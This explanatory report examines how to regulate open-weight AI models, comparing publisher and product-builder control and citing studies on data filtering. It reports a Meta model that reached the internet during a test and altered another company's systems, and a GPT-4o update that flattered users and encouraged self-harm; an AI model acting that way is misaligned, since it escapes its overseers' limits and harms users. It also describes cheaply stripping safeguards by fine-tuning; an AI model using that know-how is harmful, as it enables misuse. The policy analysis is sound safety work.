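# Regulating open-weight AI models by what their developers control

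## What a publisher of open weights controls and what it gives up

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, change and run. Its publisher, the organisation that trains and releases it, chooses its training data, how to train and test it, and whether to release it. After release, other people may adapt the model, offer it to customers, build it into a product or just use it, and the publisher has few practical means of stopping them. A legislature that wants to limit the harm such models can do has to decide which legal duties each of these parties should have.

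The stakes of releasing weights have grown as the models have become more capable. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. He cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capability. People also gain a good deal from open weights. A hospital can keep patient data on its own premises, researchers can inspect a model directly, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model to it when no large company would.

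### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of openness

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers inside that function. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model's output moves closer to the examples or earns a higher score. After training, the numbers stay fixed and determine how the model responds to any input. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file, some standard software and a strong enough computer can run the model without further contact with the publisher.

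Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in its house style. Someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for malware, sometimes for a few hundred dollars. Both use the same technique, which is one reason a publisher cannot easily allow the first and prevent the second.

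With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests through a website or an API, which lets one program call another. With an open-weight model, the weights are public, but the training data and training code usually are not. The publisher of a fully open model releases those as well, so outsiders can study how the model was made and, with enough money, train it again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most models casually called "open source" are only open-weight. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models, produced the framework together.

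Even three categories are too few for some purposes. *Unbundling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, treats data, model artifacts, source code, documentation, metadata and infrastructure as separate components that a developer can open to different degrees. This matters for regulation because the public can have a model's weights and still know almost nothing about its data.

### One model from data to use

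Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released on 15 July 2026, shows how the stages fit together.

Thinking Machines Lab began by collecting text, images, audio and video. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the material came from the public internet, third parties and synthetic generation, and the company may have filtered it for quality or safety. Outsiders can learn little more than this. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, a post on his software blog, found "almost nothing of interest" in the separate document on training data.

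Thinking Machines then carried out the main training run on 45 trillion tokens (a token is a word, a piece of a word, or a small piece of an image or sound). The resulting model has 975 billion weights, about 41 billion of which are active for any one token. According to Raschka's *Inkling Architecture Benchmark Notes*, the company next trained the model on synthetic examples from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the remaining computing went into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Thinking Machines was therefore a downstream user of Moonshot's model before it became a publisher. Developers also do their safety training after the main run, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests.

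Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports the company's own tests of dangerous knowledge and misuse, and names four outside organisations that had early access. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, to see what a hostile modifier would get. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. This finding covers only the added, or marginal, risk and not how dangerous the existing models are. It also comes from the company that wanted to publish the weights.

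To release the model, Thinking Machines had to do little more than upload the weights to Hugging Face, a website that stores models for download. The model's page there includes a few lines of code that visitors can use to run it on their own machines. The full version needs at least two terabytes of graphics memory, which means eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or sixteen of its H200s. A compressed version runs on four B300s. A hobbyist will not have that hardware at home, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent it.

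People without the hardware can use a host, a service that stores weights or runs the model for customers. Thinking Machines is one, through its fine-tuning service Tinker, and there are others. A host may know little about the model it serves. For example, NVIDIA's page for the model, *thinkingmachines inkling*, lists the methods used to collect and label the testing data as "Undisclosed".

Modifiers can now fine-tune Inkling, and product builders can connect it to data, tools and users. In the model card, Thinking Machines Lab advises product builders to run their own evaluations, to add content filters, rate limits and monitoring, and to keep the model out of medical and legal decisions unless they have adapted and checked it for that field and arranged human oversight. The lab can give this advice to everyone who downloads the model, but it cannot see who follows it. It also cannot see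 users' requests unless they pass through its own service.

| Stage | Who decides: closed model | Who decides: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering data | Developer | Publisher |
| Main training | Developer | Publisher |
| Safety training | Developer | Publisher, though others can later train over it |
| Testing before release | Developer, with testers it invites | Publisher, with testers it invites |
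| Release | Developer, which can reverse the decision | Publisher, which cannot |
| Hosting | Developer, with cloud companies it chooses | Anyone with the hardware |
| Modification | Developer; customers only through a service it runs | Anyone with the hardware and the skill |
| Building into a product | Product builder, within the developer's terms and filters | Product builder, with its own filters or none |
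| Use | User, where the developer can watch and intervene | User, where the host or product builder may watch, or nobody |

Up to the decision to release, an open-weight publisher controls nearly the same things as a closed developer. It has as much say over its data and training, and the law can demand the same of both at those stages.

### What the publisher loses with each download

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit how fast customers send requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls "with respect to that copy". Toh and Jain have an interest in making this point because they want to keep the most capable models off public download sites, but it follows from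 how the technology works.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor, rate-limit or revoke the use of private copies. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's servers, where software can flag a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents. The developer can also cap the requests from one account, which slows down somebody producing fraudulent emails by the million, or close the account. A private copy sends nothing back to the developer and requires no account, so only the owner's hardware limits the number of requests.

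Some safeguards are part of a model's weights, and others run outside them. A closed developer typically uses filters to screen requests and answers, which it can tighten quickly when someone finds a way around them. An open-weight publisher can release filters with its model, and these help honest product builders, but anyone who has the weights can switch them off. The publisher can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, which puts the safeguard in the weights, but others can try to remove it by fine-tuning.

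The difference in control is clearest when a developer wants to withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could take down its own page, but existing copies would still work and people could keep sharing them.

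Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service*, which cover its closed models, let the company change or remove access at any time and forbid users to obtain the weights. The company could add the first of those clauses to the terms for Inkling, its open-weight model, but it would have no way to enforce it.

Z.AI and Concordia AI faced this problem when they adapted an earlier risk framework to open weights. For models of intermediate risk, the earlier framework relied on checking users' identities, restricting API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where customers deploy the model. All three depend on users reaching the model through the developer. Tse and colleagues therefore shift the effort to measures that take effect before release, and to the hosts and product builders who can still see some of what users do.

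### Control as a matter of degree

After release, a publisher loses control over each copy that others hold, but it keeps control over any version it hosts itself. In its *Service Terms of Use*, Thinking Machines Lab claims the right, but not the obligation, to monitor what customers do on its service. If the company discovered a serious flaw in Inkling, it could immediately add a filter on Tinker, but this would not change any private copies.

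A publisher can also release a corrected version. Hosts and product builders who want a safer model will probably switch, though some will do so late. But the correction only helps where people install it, and people who valued the flaw will keep the old file.

Licence terms give a publisher some further control, though it is weaker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for anyone who downloads Inkling, including on modified versions. But the company also released the model under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits nearly any use, and at least one person has relied on that licence to post an independent copy. On the copy's download page, also titled *Inkling*, the operator says that the publisher's policy is not a condition of downloading the model there. However a court would rule on this, the model is now available without the publisher's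 terms attached.

Publishers have the most options just before they upload the weights, because they can widen access to a model in stages and stop at any of them. With GLM-5.3, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the full weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. Another intermediate stage is a fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt the model with their own data while the provider keeps the weights, watches for abuse and can cut a customer off.

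Closed developers control less than the table might suggest. Researchers have stripped safety training from a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning service, as Toh and Jain acknowledge, though the developer can detect such an attack and revoke access. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much hardware and skill. But they add that such a group can remove the safeguards once and share the modified model with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

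### The EU's two classes of model

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Offering weights for download counts as putting a model on the market. The Act classifies models largely by how much computing went into training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess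 and reduce the risks their models pose, whether or not the weights are open. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per active weight per token of training data. For Inkling's main training run, this gives 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the higher threshold. This estimate is too rough to determine Inkling's class, but it suggests that the stricter duties can apply to open-weight models well short of the frontier.

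A publisher can reduce a model's risks mainly before it releases the weights. Any harm will mostly come later, through copies that the publisher cannot see or recall but that exist only because it released the weights. Should the law require only the measures a publisher can take before and at release, or also hold it responsible for what follows?

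## The case for tying duties to control, and the objections

One proposal is that the law should give each party duties only for the decisions it controls. A publisher would be responsible for how it trained and tested a model and for releasing it, and a product builder for what it let the model do. Buytaert (2026) states this idea plainly in *Responsibility follows control*. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, and openly supports open weights.

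Buytaert starts from his own project, Drupal. Anyone can copy and change its code without permission, and a criminal could use it to run a fraudulent website. Buytaert holds the site's owner responsible, because the owner decides what the site does. But the Drupal project makes decisions too. When somebody privately reports a security flaw, the project's security team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then publishes the fix and tells site owners to upgrade. If the team announced a flaw with no fix ready, it would have to answer for that, even though other people did the hacking.

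Buytaert also makes a comparison with cars. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet government safety standards, and drivers have to pass a test. States license bars, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever makes a particular decision, and Buytaert would regulate AI in the same way. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, product builders for the permissions they give a model, and users for deliberate misuse. Sites that distribute weights would have to show where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it. He would let a government block a release only in rare cases of catastrophic danger.

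Product builders get a large share of the duties because a model only produces output. A model inside a coding agent may write a command that deletes a database, but the command does nothing unless the builder has given the agent access to the database and let it run commands without a person's approval.

### Does safety depend on the model or on its use?

Buytaert's argument assumes that decisions after release make a real difference to whether a model does harm. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor defend this assumption in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The harm comes from the file, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by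 stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of known malicious links.

They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a developer should train its model to refuse to make them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right. The phishing example is also dated, because it assumes that a model writes one email and sees nothing else. An agent that picks the victims, writes to them and builds the fake login page has most of the context that the model in the example lacks, so safety training could catch more of these attacks. An attacker can still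 split the job into innocent-looking pieces and give each to a separate session.

The lawyer Fabian Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes three tests besides control. Foreseeability assigns duties to whoever can foresee a harm. Benefit assigns them to whoever profits, much as a polluter pays for cleaning up. Capability assigns them to whoever has the skill and resources to act. For most questions, these tests assign duties to the same party as control does. If a language model sometimes repeats personal data from its training set, its developer is the party that can find the problem and retrain the model. If doctors rely too much on a diagnostic tool, the hospital can notice this and train them.

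The tests give conflicting results for open weights after release. The publisher has no control over private copies, but it can easily foresee that somebody will use one to write malware. It may earn nothing from the download, or it may gain customers for its paid hosting. It may still be the only party with the expertise to repair the base model. Teichmann says the four principles work together but gives no rule for ranking them when they conflict. He does say that the AI Act treats open models more lightly because the publisher has given up control over use, so some of the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. For grey areas, he suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and who can fix it.

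### Fairness, efficiency and incentives

People defend the control principle for three different reasons, and these do not always support the same duties.

The simplest argument for tying duties to control is fairness, because a law should not punish someone for failing to do the impossible. Thinking Machines Lab cannot delete Inkling from a stranger's computer, so a law that required it to do so on request would put the company in breach even if it did nothing wrong after release. In practice such a law would ban publishing weights, and a legislature that wants a ban should debate it as one. The fairness argument rules out duties to monitor, filter or recall private copies, but not duties the publisher could have met before release.

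The efficiency argument is that duties should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom economists call the "least cost avoider". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a securities firm that uses a general AI model. The firm knows securities law and probably has a compliance department, so it can usually prevent violations more cheaply than the model's developer can.

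Where the law places liability for harm from open-weight models matters because the parties mostly can't bargain over how to prevent it. The forum post *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* discusses an old example in which a steam train sets fire to a farmer's crops. Perhaps the farmer could prevent the fires most cheaply, by planting clover, which burns less easily. According to the Coase theorem in economics, it makes no difference to efficiency who is liable, provided the railway and the farmer can bargain freely. If the railway is liable, it can pay the farmer to plant clover. But the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't know who has downloaded it, and the victim of a fraud has usually never heard of the publisher or the fraudster.

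The incentives argument is about how people will respond to a rule. If a regulator can fine a product builder for letting an agent make payments without approval, the builder will add an approval step. A publisher liable for the same omission cannot add the step, but it can buy insurance, make its model less useful or stop publishing. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a university that receives a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient got a wrong diagnosis, Ramakrishnan would hold the university liable, but not the developer unless it had some reason to expect carelessness. If developers were liable regardless, they might stop sharing models with universities, and patients would lose the benefits too.

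Incentives are also a reason to hold every party that can reduce a harm at least partly responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, warns that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor is liable for approving an agent's last step, but the designer of the memory system that caused the mistake is not.

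### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A publisher releases an open-weight model. A product builder uses it in an assistant that sends payment reminders, and a user runs the assistant. If nobody takes precautions, false payment demands will cost members of the public an expected €1,000,000 a year. Each party can take one precaution, which removes a fixed share of the harm that remains after the others' precautions.

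| Party | Precaution | Cost per year | Share of harm removed | Harm removed if acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Extra safety training | €300,000 | 40% | €400,000 |
| Product builder | Requiring a matching invoice and limiting messages per account | €150,000 | 70% | €700,000 |
| User | Checking demands before they go out | €20,000 | 90% | €900,000 |

If the user is an ordinary business that a court can find and that can pay, the user should take precautions. These cost €20,000 and leave €100,000 of harm, for a total cost of €120,000. If the product builder also took precautions, it would spend €150,000 to prevent another €70,000 of harm. The publisher would spend €300,000 to prevent another €40,000.

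Now suppose the user has only €15,000. A court can never take more than that, so €20,000 of checks would cost the user more than any judgment could, however much harm the checks would prevent. A fraudster with a false name, whose only necessary precaution is to stop, has even less to fear. The user still has a legal duty, but it prevents nothing. The cheapest party that the law can influence is now the product builder, which spends €150,000 and leaves €300,000 of harm, for a total of €450,000. That is much worse than before but less than half the cost of doing nothing.

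The fraudster could also skip the product and run the weights on private hardware, which leaves only the publisher to prevent the harm. The publisher's extra training costs €300,000 and prevents €400,000 of harm, so it is barely worthwhile. If the fraudster can remove most of that training by fine-tuning, so that it prevents only a tenth of the total harm, or €100,000, it costs more than it saves. No precaution in the model is then worth its cost, and the remaining question is whether to release the model at all, which depends on how much everyone else would lose without it.

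The example understates the publisher's usefulness because it has only one product. A publisher pays for safety training once, however many products use the model. Suppose ten builders sell similar assistants, each with €1,000,000 of expected harm and users whom the law can't reach. If all ten builders act, they spend €1.5 million and leave €3 million of harm, for a total of €4.5 million. Adding the publisher's training costs €300,000 and removes another €1.2 million of harm, which lowers the total to €3.6 million, so the publisher and the builders should all act.

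This is a problem for proposals to regulate only products. A commentary in Fortune (2023) argued that the burden of ethical use should fall on those who build products with open code, not on those who write it. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng's similar view that only specific implementations of a technology should create liability. The efficiency argument supports these views only where precautions in the model achieve little for their cost. That is an empirical question, and for open weights the answer depends heavily on how well safety training survives fine-tuning.

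### Control over a decision and over its outcome

Critics of open weights often point out that developers choose to publish them. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, describes publishing a model's weights as irreversibly imposing risk on society. Buytaert largely agrees. He counts release among the developer's decisions and accepts that, for a dangerous enough model, it could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control.

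Controlling a decision is different from controlling its outcome. A bar that serves a drunk customer doesn't control how he drives afterwards, but it can still be liable because it made its own decision badly. Likewise, a publisher decides whether to release a model but doesn't control what each downloader does with it. Control over the release is enough to justify a duty to make that decision carefully. A duty to guarantee the outcome, for example that nobody ever commits fraud with the model, would require control that the publisher doesn't have.

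The comparison with a bar is imperfect because a bartender can see the customer and refuse service, while a publisher serves everyone at once and knows only that some of them will be dangerous. But the publisher can find out how dangerous its model is, so it has to take care mostly with the model itself and the decision to release it.

The same distinction deals with the worry that companies could escape their duties by giving up control. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses the danger that, if liability depended on control, operators of automated systems could avoid it by failing to control their programs. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, expects open-model companies to try something similar by arguing that the law cannot require corrections they are unable to make. A driver who jumps out of a moving car can no longer steer it, but is responsible for having jumped. Similarly,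 a publisher that releases a model can no longer perform some duties, but is still responsible if the release was careless.

Atkinson, formerly a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes fully open models, gives the example of a Meta model that had memorised a copy of *Harry Potter*. He argues that every download probably distributed the book, and that the difficulty of correcting this is no defence. Courts may or may not accept his view of copyright, but the example fits the control principle well. Meta couldn't recall the model after release, but it had chosen the training data and could have checked beforehand what the model had memorised.

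In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) applies the argument to testing. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that excusing the successor from the same rigorous testing would make no sense, because publishing weights is a separate business decision. He is right, because the company can test both versions before anyone else has access, and a flaw in the open one would be harder to correct.

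MacCarthy is less convincing about safeguards. He answers the objection that anyone can strip them from open weights by saying that people can remove them from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave them out. But only a closed developer may be able to notice such an attack and respond. A better reply is that many users never try to remove safeguards, and that even a weak one may be worth having if it takes little effort to add. That gives a publisher a reason to install safeguards, but not to rely on them when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

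#### Harris's case against exemptions

When the EU was considering exemptions for open-source models, Harris, a former Meta employee, argued against them. Other people had stripped the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 and posted the result on Hugging Face. One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, if not fully coherent, answers to questions about bombs and mass killing. Harris also looked for rules that should apply only to open models, but found that almost every sensible one should apply to closed models too, although closed developers could comply more easily.

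In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from accident law. He compares special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that shielded charities from liability for harm they caused. By this reasoning, someone who gives something to the public still has to take reasonable care, however generous the gift.

These are good arguments against exempting open models from duties that apply before release, when a publisher has about as much control as a closed developer.

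Harris also wanted governments to pause all new open releases until, among other conditions, removing a model's safety features cost nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch. That condition depends on what other people can do to the weights after release. Ramakrishnan reports that research on safeguards this robust has not yet succeeded, so for now the condition would amount to a ban. Harris would exempt models whose developers can show that nobody could turn them to harmful uses, but few capable general-purpose models could meet that test. The claim that open and closed developers should have the same duties doesn't justify a ban. A ban may be right for some models, but it needs evidence of how dangerous they are.

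Atkinson's proposed exemption would also protect few open-weight releases. It would apply only to nonprofit research organisations that release their work for non-commercial use and allow only verified researchers to access it. A model that anyone can download fails the last condition. The exemption covers conduct that would otherwise break the law, such as copying protected works, so a publisher with lawful data would not need it.

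The distinction between decisions and outcomes therefore settles some disputes. Planning to give a model away does not excuse a publisher from testing it, and a legislature cannot reasonably require the publisher to recall private copies. The distinction does not settle how much care a release requires, or who should compensate a victim when everyone except the criminal was careful.

### Misuse that a publisher can foresee

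Some critics think a publisher should be responsible for any misuse it could have foreseen, even if it could not have controlled the person who misused the model. Harris proposes liability for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including every risk he discusses, from fraud to biological weapons.

Ramakrishnan shows why this could go too far. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet and steal from it. In another case, a model makes sending emails much more efficient and a criminal uses it to spread malware. A developer could foresee both in general terms, but Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing a useful model. Developers would also have trouble insuring against misuse of a general-purpose model, because the range of possible misuse is so wide. They might respond by making their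 models refuse too much. If a developer were liable whenever someone used information about a medicine to harm themselves, it would have a reason to withhold safe dosages from everyone else.

He also rejects the opposite view, that developers should have no liability for foreseeably enabling misuse, and calls it indefensible in both law and principle. He favours negligence, under which a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, given the model's benefits as well as its risks.

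Foreseeability is easier to apply as a test of how carefully the publisher decided to release its model. Nearly every publisher can predict that some people will use its model to write fraudulent emails, but there may be little it can do about this at a reasonable cost. Suppose instead that testing before release shows that the model gives much better help with making a pathogen than anything already available. The publisher then knows of a specific danger and can retrain the model, restrict access or keep the weights private. If it publishes anyway and a stranger uses the model to carry out an attack, the stranger's role is a poor excuse.

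Under this approach, the publisher has to look for dangers that come with the model itself, while product builders look for those that come with a particular use. For example, an employer that uses a system to screen job applicants should check it for discrimination. Teichmann divides the work similarly. But a publisher that never tests its model will foresee very little, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that developers may prefer not to discover a form of misuse they can't prevent. So the foreseeability test has to include what a careful publisher would have found.

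### When nobody seems answerable

Dividing duties among several parties can also leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it, and a user then causes harm. Each company can blame the others, and the victim will struggle to prove how much each contributed. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes a similar point about agents, and adds that open models make responsibility even harder to divide.

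Writing down separate duties before any harm occurs, instead of leaving everything to lawsuits, avoids part of this problem. A regulator can check whether a publisher tested its model and whether a product builder kept logs without deciding what share of an injury each one caused. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) endorses the instinct to trace an action from provider to deployer to overseer and give each the responsibility it can bear, but it argues that current rules don't go back far enough to cover the many decisions that shaped the model's own judgment.

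After an injury, the law can put more of the burden of proof on the companies. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests using the American system for cleaning up polluted sites as a model, in which each contributor pays its share and must supply the evidence if it thinks it should pay less. A forum proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would make whoever runs a model liable for what it does. If Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would be liable for Kimi's actions. A company could no longer avoid liability by choosing an open model and blaming its publisher. But the rule does little about a fraudster who runs the weights at home under a false name, which is also the case left without a good answer in the worked example.

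Someone might then argue that the publisher should pay because it has money. *Governing AI Agents* proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers who profit from good uses of AI should, morally, bear some of the costs of bad uses, though they see no legal way to enforce this. These are reasons to compensate victims, and they can apply to a publisher that did nothing wrong.

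*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, warns that people who sue already tend to choose the richest defendant over the most blameworthy one. It describes an agent that a Chinese start-up sold mainly to Westerners, built on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. An injured customer in the United States would probably find Anthropic the easiest to sue, even if the start-up had made the mistake. If suing the model developer became the rule, the start-up would have less reason to be careful with its next product.

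A compensation fund could pay victims without blaming the richest company for the harm. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the American fund for vaccine injuries, which makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government has not concluded that a vaccine caused the injury. AI companies could pay into a similar fund while remaining liable for their own carelessness. Legislators would still have to decide how much a publisher of open-weight models should contribute when it earns nothing from most of the copies in use.

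## Duties on training data and documentation

Training data is the clearest place to put a duty on the publisher, because the publisher chooses it before anyone else has the model and the choice affects every copy. A model trained on papers about making viruses more infectious will probably learn something from them. If the publisher leaves those papers out, every copy lacks that knowledge, including copies whose owners have switched off all the filters.

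Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during the main training run. Safety training comes later and mostly teaches a model not to use some of what it knows. Tse and colleagues argue that data choices outlast other safeguards because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. But someone may be able to teach the model that ability later, so the case for requiring publishers to filter their data depends on how hard that is.

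### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model. Most of the team came from the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes fully open models.

The filter had two stages. In the first, software searched the training data for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. In the second, a small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checked the remaining documents and removed those it classified as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the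 word search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the unfiltered data and the others from filtered versions. The researchers compared them on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which a model can't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss in the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading.

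Next, they attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of such an attack. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best of those safeguards.

The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. This quickly undid the best of the later safeguards but did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out of the models. So a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could accidentally remove a safeguard added later, but is unlikely to restore filtered knowledge. This may matter to a regulator as much as the deliberate attacks do, because most people who modify models mean no harm.

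Filtering does much less when a user supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract that contained each answer. A later safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

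This is a serious limit, because an agent with a search tool can look for papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the papers directly, so the model would add little. That may be true of their test, in which a layperson could easily answer each question after reading the abstract. The argument is less convincing for a model that can combine twenty papers and explain them to someone who couldn't understand any of them. Models of the size they tested are far too weak to show whether this happens.

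### The cost of putting the knowledge back

Fine-tuning a model for ten thousand steps is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one full attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost roughly $50. This assumes that the attacker knows how to fine-tune a model and already has suitable text. O'Brien's team used a dataset that its owners share only with registered users, so an attacker might have to collect something similar, which could take far more effort than the fine-tuning.

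Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change what a protein does. Developers typically release them with open weights and have preferred data filtering as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, which works with genomes, excluded from its training data the viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

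The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins limited the models' performance on those proteins but not on others, and the effect grew with model size. One test ranked mutations by the models' predictions and by laboratory measurements, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

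But when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, the models regained nearly all of the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. An attacker would have little trouble finding the data, since most of the relevant sequences are public.

Recovery took more computing for larger models. The largest needed roughly three to six times as much as one between a fifth and a quarter of its size. If the computing needed kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with a trillion weights would cost about $27,000. This is a very rough guess, because language models may behave differently and the computing needed rose faster than size between some of the smaller models. That sum would deter a hobbyist, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

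The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Both found that filtering removes a chosen ability with little damage to others, and neither found a filter that would be expensive for a competent attacker with the right data to undo. Undoing a filter is harder without that data. The protein models learned about a viral family mostly from that family's own sequences, although fine-tuning on laboratory data about non-viral proteins recovered part of the lost ability. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to the dangerous data, which a publisher can't do alone if the data is already public.

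#### Stronger versions of filtering

Later work has made the knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during the main run, also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-weight model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did. Stronger suppression also makes the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it is supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved as the models grew.

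Filtering is hardest to justify for knowledge that has both good and bad uses. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses is less useful to someone developing a vaccine. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, acknowledges that what matters in such cases is what a user can get out of the model. They still think filtering is the safer option, because safeguards added later are so weak. They suggest that a closed developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users.

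An open-weight publisher could do something similar by publishing the filtered weights and running the complete model on its own servers for vetted researchers. This would mean training two large models, which would be expensive. Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible shortcut, in which a developer trains one model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of its weights, then removes that part before release.

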